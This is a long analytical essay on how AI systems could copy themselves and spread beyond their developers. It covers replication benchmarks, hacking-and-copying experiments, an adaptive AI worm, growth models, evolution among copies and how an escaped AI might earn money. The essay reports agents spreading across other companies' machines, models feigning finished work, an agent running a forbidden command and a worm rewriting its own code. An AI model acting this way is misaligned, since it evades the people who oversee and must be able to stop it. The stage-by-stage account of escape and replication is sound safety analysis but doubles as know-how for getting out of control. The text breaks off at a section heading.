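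Training also affects how AI agents behave, and it can change quickly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation, so they could behave better or worse in a real situation. If a few months of work can change the rate this much, neither figure is a good estimate for a superintelligence trained by other methods.

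The incidents are better evidence that an AI can have reason to spread even if it has no interest in its own survival. The July agents had little interest in surviving, but they spread across other companies' machines because they thought it would help them pass. Agents with the same disposition and a task that lasted for years would have reason to keep themselves running and to start copies wherever they could find room. The July agents stopped when their runs ended or someone cut off their access, but a copy on a machine that nobody was watching might not be stopped in either way.

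## How an AI copies itself, and what tests have shown

The agents in the July attack grew in number by recruiting others that OpenAI had already started. An AI that wanted copies beyond its developer's reach would have to set them up itself, which takes five stages:

1. It reaches the file that holds its weights.
2. It reaches another machine, because someone gave it access, because it rented the machine or because it broke in.
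3. It moves the weights, its agent software and its instructions to that machine.
4. It starts the copy and checks that it works.
5. The copy does the same again on a further machine.

Most of the tests so far skip at least one stage, so a success rate means little until one knows where the test began.

### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* objects that the study had statistical gaps and points out that the copying amounted to little more than an agent typing commands to copy files, run them and check for errors.

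That description is fair, but those commands are most of what copying a model involves. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues, at the same university, repeated the exercise with 32 models and ten trials each. Eleven models succeeded, the smallest of which had 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. The agents worked out what software the target machine lacked and installed it, and some shut down other programs that got in their way.

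All the agents already had access to the target machine and to their own weights, so the study tested only whether they could move the weights and start the copy. Pan and colleagues also tried harder scenarios. In one, the target machine had little disk space and incomplete software. In another, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down. Some agents then copied themselves without being told to, but this test was as contrived as the other staged tests of that period.

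The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, covers more of the process, with 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining the weights, replicating onto other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and staying on the new machines without people regaining control. *RepliBench* tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model could reach 50% while succeeding in about 7% of single attempts.

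The models did well where the steps were clear, such as ordering a server of the right size from a cloud company. They struggled to pass identity checks, to set up agents that would keep running, and to get weights past realistic protections. Some also avoided tasks without openly refusing, for example by claiming to have finished work they had never started or by leaving out a step that seemed unethical. A low score could reflect reluctance as well as inability.

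The AI Security Institute concluded that models did not yet pose an immediate threat of autonomous replication, but that this could change quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a later report in which the institute's measure of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Testing each part of replication separately is a good way to rule it out, since a model that can't do an essential part can't do the whole. It is less useful for showing that a model could succeed. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) still estimates self-replication by combining success rates on separate tasks, but the result is hard to interpret because it depends on whether the model can retry. A model that succeeds at each of five stages 60% of the time gets through all five in a row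 about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). If it can try each stage up to three times and the attempts are independent, it gets through about 72% of the time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the only two studies it considers, the Fudan study and RepliBench, point in opposite directions. The results don't really conflict, since a model may be able to copy itself to a machine it has access to but unable to pay for a machine or obtain guarded weights. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the tests that matter most now.

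SOCK, a benchmark from 2025, grades models on whether they can copy themselves, whether their copying persists, and whether it works on different computer set-ups. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, also from 2025, put agents in charge of programs running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share work. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. An agent whose job is to keep a service running may have an ordinary reason to start more instances, so this is better evidence about how agents manage a workload than about a wish to escape.

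### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the stages in a single test. They set up a host machine with an agent on it and a target machine that ran a website with a planted flaw. They told the agent, in one instruction, to break into the target, find login details there, and install a model with its agent software. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

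The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are not public. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026), the researchers asked them to install Qwen instead.

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
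| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

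Opus 4.6 came nine months after Opus 4. Almost all of the improvement was in moving the weights and getting the copy to work, because Opus 4 could already break in. It took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights in only 8 and got a copy to respond in 2. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but mostly failed to get the model working afterward. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, moved the weights every time and got 29 copies to respond.

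The success rates leave out refusals because Air and colleagues wanted to measure what models can do, not what they are willing to do. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15% and Qwen3.6-27B's to 27%. Refusals hinder misuse, but not reliably, because whether a model refused depended on how the researchers described the exercise.

Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough for one high-end chip, could do the whole job with its own weights. That matters more than its equal rate with GPT-5.4. The equal rates don't show that the two models are equally capable, because they used different agent software, Qwen split the job between two agents, and Qwen's weights made a smaller file than the 119 gigabytes that GPT-5.4 had to move.

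The result for Opus 4.6 is evidence about its skill but not about its ability to spread, because each success produced another working copy of Qwen rather than of Claude. An AI with goals of its own would have little reason to regard this as copying itself, since Qwen might not share those goals.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could continue the process. They took copies that agents had set up and had them target more machines with different flaws. Excluding runs it refused, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second-step runs and 6% of third-step runs. It refused none of 114 attempts at the second step but 327 of 421 at the third. A copy has the same weights as the original, so it may refuse the same tasks, and a single refusal is enough to end a chain of copies.

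In the most ambitious run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, then left it alone. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. The process repeated in Finland and then India, with a different planted flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to attack another machine when the researchers stopped the experiment. This shows that a full chain is possible, but we can't estimate from one success how often it would happen. If every step had the 33% success rate in the table, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps.

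In some successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of transferring the weights from its own machine. The researchers had given no hint that it could do this. An AI that runs on an open-weight model can therefore set up a copy even if it can't read its own files, as long as it can identify which model that is.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

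A month later, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge reported a larger test. An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it targets. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, each with at least one planted flaw. Each run lasted seven days, without human help.

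On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies was seven generations. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, and most failures were due to mistakes in the code the model wrote. But other copies could always try again, and each might try something different. Using only public information, the worm also took control of machines in 41 of 67 attempts that relied on flaws published after its model's training had ended.

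Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy 88% of the time, though with a good deal of help from the researchers. The agent kept making errors when installing the necessary software, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the job and left it to deal with whatever went wrong.

The main runs also left out much of the work of copying a model. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models), so they let all the copies in every run share them. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a machine with a suitable processor in about 69% of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines on the network represented computers with such a processor. Copies on the other machines can send their requests to a machine that has a model, so most copies consist of the agent software alone.

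Several times, the worm changed its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues therefore couldn't rely on the worm's record of its actions, so they checked each machine directly. They also put every barrier confining the worm to the test network on systems it couldn't reach.

Another June study, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested only breaking in. It gave 19 models the addresses of 300 servers and some standard security tools. Each server ran one program with a known, serious flaw and either one or three programs without such a flaw. Depending on the model, between 10.7% and 69.3% of the break-ins succeeded. Models with higher general ability scores did better, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers. Adding more safe programs made little difference.

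These rates are generous because a model got credit for a server if it succeeded once in three tries, all the flaws were already public, and nobody was defending the servers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six systems on networks more like a real company's and calls the systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They overlooked hidden weaknesses, varied a lot from run to run, and had trouble with the long series of steps that follows a first break-in. An AI needs to get through such a series to copy itself, though it can fail many times and still succeed if it has many targets.

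### Agents that copy only a few text files

An agent may be able to copy itself, in a sense, without copying its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes agents that people build with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, define each agent's character and behavior and distinguish it from other agents. The agent sends requests to a model that a company runs, and someone pays for each one.

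In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself while she sleeps. BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies the text files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and roughly the same aims. The file transfer takes less than a second, and almost any cheap server will do, because the server doesn't have to run a model.

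The copy is easy to make but depends on other people. Someone has to pay for the server and the model requests, and either the hosting company or the model's provider can cut it off. The agent could then switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, but if the new model is weaker, the agent keeps its memories and is less able to use them. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and predicts that the problem will arrive before models escape with their weights, because this kind of copying takes much less skill.

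A superintelligence could spread its notes and instructions in the same way. If the weights never left the developer, the developer could stop every copy by turning off one service, but it would have difficulty noticing the copies. As the essay points out, an agent of this kind looks like any other web application that sends questions to a model, and a developer with millions of customers would serve many such applications.

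An AI that can't reach its own weights might also be able to pass on part of its character by training a model it can reach, a middle way between copying weights and copying text. *Persona self replication experiment*, a forum post from April 2026, describes training GPT-4o further so that its weights supported a particular character. That character then directed the training of an ordinary GPT-4o, and later of Llama 3.3, to produce the same character in them. The original had trouble telling the result from itself. This is only weak evidence that the copies shared its goals, because a model can learn to sound like another without having the same goals.

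### How much the weak targets matter

Security experts have been less impressed by these results than AI safety researchers have. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who says the test environments are often "like soft jelly". He thinks the results might look much less frightening in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade's agents had the address of their target. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

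In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says that copying a large model is very different from copying a small worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention, and he considers it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. He is more worried about criminals who use AI to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* judges that the worm from the June study would have been easy to detect, since it was slow and did little to hide. But Guan and colleagues deliberately left out concealment to make their work less useful to criminals, so we can infer little from it about a worm designed to hide.

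Air and colleagues accept most of the criticism of their targets. They think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. They reply that they set out mainly to test what happens after a break-in, and that the ability to break in is improving separately. They also doubt that the traffic would give the agents away. Firms that work with AI routinely move large models, the agents transferred the files in several ways, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder.

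The comparison with 10 days is a bit too favourable to the agents. Many human intruders move little data and try hard to stay hidden, whereas a copied model keeps busy an expensive chip that somebody is probably paying for. The rest of the reply seems reasonable, and the attack on Hugging Face two months later strengthened it, although the agents did not install a copy of their model there. Some agents have broken into real systems and others have copied models onto weak ones, but no agent in these tests and incidents has done both.

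Critics also point out, correctly, that Palisade's agents copied themselves because someone told them to. That matters for predicting what the same models would do if left alone, but less for judging whether they can copy themselves.

A more realistic test would be hard to run responsibly, because nobody should release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see how far it gets. Uuk and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to get evidence about the most dangerous abilities that clearly applies to the outside world, and that this would reflect a limit on what researchers can safely do, not the absence of those abilities. Critics will therefore probably always be able to say, sometimes correctly, that the targets were too easy.

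### What a superintelligence could do at each stage

In these tests, agents failed mostly because they wrote faulty code, ran out of time, or lost track of a long task. A superintelligence would rarely fail for those reasons, but other obstacles would remain.

| Stage | What current systems have done | What could still stop a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | Most tests supplied them; in 2025, models struggled with realistic protections | The developer keeps the file where the AI cannot read it |
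| Reach another machine | Got into 10.7% to 69.3% of servers with known flaws | It has no connection to the outside |
| Move the weights | Opus 4.6 moved Qwen's weights in all 35 runs in which it took control | The file is too large for the connection, or someone notices the transfer |
| Start the copy | Opus 4.6 got a response from 29 of those 35 copies | The machine lacks suitable chips |
| Repeat the process | One chain reached three further machines | There are too few suitable machines left |

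Reaching another machine would probably be the easiest stage for a superintelligence with an internet connection. It needs only one to begin with, and some computers have flaws that their owners know about but haven't fixed. It may not have to break in at all if it can rent a server or persuade someone to lend it one. It could also easily install the software it needs. A copy would be as capable as the original, so whatever worked the first time would probably work again, at least until defenders reacted or suitable hardware ran out.

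How quickly an AI can move its weights depends partly on equipment. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Sending that much data takes about nine days at 10 megabits per second and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Greater intelligence would not make the connection faster. The AI could train a smaller model to send instead, but that model would be less capable and might not share its goals.

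Whether an AI can reach its weights depends more on where people keep them than on how intelligent it is. The weights of an open-weight model are already public. A closed laboratory can keep the weights on machines that the AI has no permission to read, but this is difficult because some machine has to load the weights whenever the model runs. A company that uses a superintelligence for its own research will also be tempted to give it access to the systems that train and run models. The administrator access that agents gained at OpenAI in July is not the same as access to the weights, but it shows that agents can get further inside a developer's network than the developer intended.

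A superintelligence in a laboratory might also run its first unauthorised copy on the developer's own machines, where one more instance among thousands could be easy to miss. The developer could still switch those machines off, but the copy could give the AI time to work unmonitored on getting out.

If escaped AIs built the superintelligence on rented or stolen machines, they would have its weights from the start and already have been through all five stages.

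## How fast copies could multiply

Each new copy of an AI can make more copies, so a single escaped copy could lead to a large population. The pace depends partly on the AI's size, because each copy must be sent over a network to a machine with enough memory to run it.

### The size of one copy

Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 5 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 11 hours. Running the copy requires accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, the parameters alone need at least 63 of them, and the copy needs extra memory for the text it is working on.

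A 27-billion-parameter model, such as the smallest Qwen that copied itself in Palisade's test, takes up 27 gigabytes at the same precision. It crosses the same connection in under four minutes and fits on one accelerator. Air and colleagues note that it is under the 40-billion-parameter limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for a top consumer graphics card.

Nobody knows where a superintelligence would fall in this range. If it were as big as the largest current models, it could run only where dozens of accelerators are close together.

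### Whether a superintelligence could shrink

The easiest way to shrink a model is to store each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the 5-terabyte file becomes 2.5 terabytes, and a copy needs 32 accelerators instead of 63. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the precision can't be reduced much further.

A bigger reduction means training a smaller model to imitate the original. Hintze measured how much ability is lost when one model is trained on another's output, though the two models were the same size. The original was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models available. It generated all the training text for the new model, which started from random weights. After 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which took about two days on one accelerator, the new model had recovered about a third of the original's lead over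 random guessing on standard tests. It did worst on text unlike what the original tended to generate unprompted. A curve that levels off at 41% and a straight line that keeps rising fit the results equally well.

A superintelligence could do much better than this by choosing training examples carefully, adding real data and starting from a capable open-weight model. But a much smaller model would probably still have less knowledge than the superintelligence that trained it.

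The superintelligence could also stay where it is and use small models as helpers. Guan and colleagues say that models that fit on one accelerator lose track of long tasks, forget what they found earlier, write unreliable code and know less about specialised subjects. The researchers suspect that the missing knowledge matters most, and they made up for much of it by giving their worm's model the right information at each step. A superintelligence could write far better instructions than they did, but the helpers would still be on their own when something happened that the instructions didn't cover. If the helpers had to ask the superintelligence for advice, people could cut off that advice by switching off one system.

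### A simple model of growth

Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day and lasts L days on average before someone removes it or its machine fails. Over its life it makes b × L copies. This is its reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, and the population grows only if the number is greater than one.

Each day, every copy adds b copies and a fraction 1/L of the copies disappears, so the population grows at a net rate of b − 1/L per day. The doubling time in days is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate.

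| New copies per day (b) | Average life in days (L) | Reproduction number | Net growth rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | Doubles every 0.8 days |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | Doubles every 7.7 days |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Halves every 0.7 days |

At the rate in the last row, a thousand copies would fall to about one within a week. The first two rows have the same reproduction number, but people would have ten times as long to react in the second.

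A model's size limits b. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a copy of the 5-terabyte model can send its weights only about twice a day, however capable it is, so its population dies out if copies last less than about 11 hours on average. A small model that needed an hour per copy, the slow end of what Palisade measured, would die out only if its copies lasted less than an hour on average. At 10 gigabits per second, the minimum average lifetime the large model's copies need falls from 11 hours to 67 minutes, if sending the file is the only delay.

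Even a population with a reproduction number above one can die out early by chance, because someone may find the first copy before it has made another. In this model, the chance that a single copy's line of descendants dies out is one divided by the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 2, that chance is one half, and if ten copies escape separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. Catching the first copy is therefore worth much more than catching one of the thousands that might follow.

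The formula also assumes that copies disappear independently. This assumption fails if they all rent machines from one hosting company, which could close every account at once. It also fails for agents like those in *Personality Self-Replicators* if they all depend on one company's model.

### What happens when machines run out

Growth at a steady rate can't last, because each copy needs somewhere to run. Suppose the copies can reach K suitable machines, each with room for one copy. When N machines are full, only a share 1 − N/K of the attempts to copy will find a free one. The population then changes each day by

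b × N × (1 − N/K) − N/L.

With b = 1, L = 10 and 10,000 machines, a population that starts from one copy grows as follows:

| Day | Copies if machines were unlimited | Copies with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 89 |
| 10 | 8,100 | 4,300 |
| 15 | 730,000 | 8,900 |
| 20 | 66 million | 9,000 |

The ceiling makes almost no difference on day 5, so it is hard to predict from early growth where it will stop. The population settles at 9,000, when new copies only replace those that disappear. In general, it settles at a share of 1 − 1/(b × L) of the machines, where b is the copying rate and L is the life of each copy. Shortening that life from ten days to two would lower the share from 90% to 50%, and one day or less would bring it to zero.

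A large model hits the ceiling much sooner. If each of the 10,000 machines has one 80-gigabyte accelerator, together they can hold at most 158 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model, about seven doublings from one. A superintelligence could find more machines than a weaker system, waste fewer attempts and keep its copies running longer. Its copies would multiply faster and reach a higher total, but growth would still level off when the suitable chips ran out, and building more chips takes factories and time.

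### Measured and projected spread

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested reached an average of 5.1 generations in seven days. Going from one machine to about 21 takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days if growth was steady. Growth probably wasn't steady, because the network had only 33 machines and the worm failed to get into some of them. Guan and colleagues also warn that sharing the researchers' processors may have made the worm look faster than it would be elsewhere. On a real network, copies without a processor of their own might have to wait for the few machines that had one.

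Ordinary worms can spread much faster than a worm that has to work out each attack, because that reasoning takes time and computing power. In 2017 an ordinary worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a similar growth model to project how an attack could spread between agents through the messages they exchange. It assumes 40,000 agents running the OpenClaw program, each in contact with five others per round. With one underlying model, 84% of infection attempts succeeded, so each infected agent would at first infect 4.2 others per round. The projection nears its ceiling after seven or eight rounds. Even under what *AgentWorm* calls an extreme assumption, the infection settles between 37% and 58% of agents, depending on the model. The projection treats all agents as equally well connected, which real ones are not. The attack also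 spreads text rather than model weights, so the projection is better evidence about how quickly many existing agents could change their behaviour than about how quickly an AI could create new ones.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

If a model could run on household devices, it could make far more copies than it could on accelerators alone. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 12, 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested how close small models are to spreading across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

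The researchers first tested whether small models can run on such hardware and set themselves up there. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so it ran a small piece. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day.

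That is very slow for an agent. If setting up one copy took 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, the boxes would need a day and a half to write them, not counting reading time. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. They think people would still struggle to stop it, since no single machine would control all the others.

To test spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and planted an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

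Small models did better when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copying may therefore speed up as the population grows, even if no copy is more intelligent than the first.

### What the critics and the authors say about it

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project and runs the software company CIQ, argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate the headline's claim.

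Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged much of this themselves. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that they call their result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices needed no login. They also disclosed that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

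The separate server is the most serious limit. GLM-5.2 could set up models on other machines but could not move there itself, so people could switch off the central server it ran on. No single system in the study did everything the warning describes. Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions is less serious, as was the similar complaint about Palisade's test. The missing logins matter a lot for growth, because the test measured how well a model can copy itself to open devices, but not how often it would find one or how long a copy there would last.

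The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

A home experiment gives some idea of how much hardware could limit copying. In Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters ran on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, alongside the computer's normal work. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second and followed simple rules, but when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, and the computer had only 3 to spare. This was one evening's test on one machine, but the problem is probably common. A model small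 enough to share a cheap device may be too unreliable to spread, while a better one may take so much memory that the owner notices something is wrong.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. As of early December, that deadline is a few weeks away, and checking the prediction would require repeating the test with newer small models. Small models can already do something similar on better hardware, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's test. Even if the prediction comes true, it will only show that a small model can spread across open devices in a simplified test, which doesn't mean one can spread across other people's televisions.

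It would also be weak evidence of where a superintelligence could run. Holding 5 terabytes of weights would take 1,250 boxes with 4 gigabytes each, and they would have to exchange data for every token. A superintelligence of that size might use household devices to run small helpers or store files, but it would need a data centre to think at a useful speed.

### When copies start to evolve

The copies may also change as they multiply. Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, inherited differences, and some variants leaving more offspring than others. Hintze points out that copying a file of weights exactly provides only reproduction. However many exact copies there are, they have no inherited differences for selection to act on.

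To see what imperfect copying would do, Hintze built tiny language models that each wrote out the program for training the next one. Mistakes in the writing served as mutations. The first model made exact copies of itself only about 5.5% of the time. In a population of 100 models competing for a fixed amount of computing power, that figure had risen to 92% after 16 generations. It rose because the more accurate models left more offspring that worked, even though nobody had scored them on accuracy.

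When selection was for speed alone, however, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took over the population because it reproduced so quickly. The population died out in the next generation because those offspring could not reproduce.

Hintze also changed the weights at random from one generation to the next. Average performance on a simple task rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes built up. Twelve populations survived because a mutation had disabled the code that made the changes, so every later copy was exact and evolution stopped. Hintze therefore thinks that evolution among models that copy their own weights may limit itself.

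Traits that don't affect reproduction can drift. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that didn't affect which offspring survived, and mutations altered 26 of them in 300 steps. An AI's goals could drift in the same way if copying were imperfect and the goals didn't affect how many copies it left. If some goals led to more copying than others, selection would favour those goals, whatever the first AI's goals were.

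The growth model gives a rough idea of how long faster copies could take to spread. Suppose one copy in a hundred has an inherited difference that lets it make 1.1 copies a day instead of 1. If there is plenty of room, the faster copies make up half of the population after about 46 days. But in the example with 10,000 machines, the machines are nearly full by day 15. New copies then have to wait for a free place, and the faster copies increase their share only about a tenth as quickly.

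Copies with identical weights might still evolve through their notes. The conditions for evolution are met if some notes help a copy make more copies and the new copies inherit those notes. The improvement in Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary learning, because models wrote down what might help the next one. Hintze describes a related possibility, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on text that it inherits and alters. This would take far less computing power than training a new model from scratch, and each copy could pass on what it had learned. Nobody appears to have tested the full process.

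A superintelligence that made only exact copies of itself to protect its goals would not need evolution to adapt, because it could work out improvements itself. But every copy would have to follow the same policy. If even one began retraining its own copies, it could produce descendants with different goals.

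## Getting money and computing power with no answerable owner

A machine that can run a copy of an AI nearly always belongs to someone who expects payment for its use. To run more copies of itself, an AI therefore needs money or a way to use machines without paying. How it gets either one largely determines whether anyone answers for what it does next.

### What makes a resource accountable

When an AI rents a server on a retailer's account, four things keep the retailer answerable. The hosting company has checked the retailer's identity, a contract states what the retailer may do, the bank records each payment, and anyone the server harms can sue the retailer, which has stock that a court could order it to sell.

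If no retailer is responsible for the AI, the name, contract or bank record may be missing, and even these are of little use if there is nobody to sue. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a known owner may be dead, abroad, hard to find or too poor to pay damages. They compare tying every AI action to a human with the identity checks banks must run on their customers.

They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI app improve their home internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. Even careful users have some reason to make their AIs' actions hard to trace,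 since a clear record might lead a lawyer to them.

### Earning it

The simplest way for an AI to get money is to sell work. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the AI what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

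The shopkeeper also got an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Anthropic staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

People stocked the shelves. They also had to approve every purchase, because Anthropic had not given the AI access to a payment system. Anthropic would have had to answer for any illegal deal. The AIs nearly made one, a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, before an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

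In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold things for staff. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls because its human had said it could buy itself a gift for under $5. Legally, the balls would belong to the human. Anthropic described the experiment as a pilot with self-selected employees (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026), so the results are weak evidence about trade between strangers. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, also tests AIs on a simulated business called Vending-Bench, but Anthropic warns that simulations are limited because real customers behave unexpectedly.

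The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a better guide to what AI labour might earn. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as 3D modelling, graphic design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%.

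The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. An agent that succeeds on 16.1% of them would earn about $97 per attempt. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, so it would have lost money if it spent the full amount. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 and would have earned about $50. These estimates are rough because the agents may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects. They also leave out the cost of finding clients and the harm to a freelancer's reputation from failing five projects in six. But they suggest that the best agents of mid-2026 were close to covering their costs, while those of October 2025 would have earned only about $15 per attempt.

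An agent that cheats its clients might earn more than its score implies, at least until they complain. In one 3D design project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model file.

Newer systems do better on at least some office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AIs on regular tasks at their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the grading criteria, but a report that meets two thirds of the requirements may be worth nothing to a client. A superintelligence, by assumption, could do nearly all of these jobs.

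Freelance platforms usually pay a named person, so an AI would need a human to hold the account, and that human would answer for the work. An AI could avoid this by selling directly to customers who pay in cryptocurrency, but it would have fewer customers, because many businesses want an invoice from someone they can sue.

### Whether a copy can pay for itself

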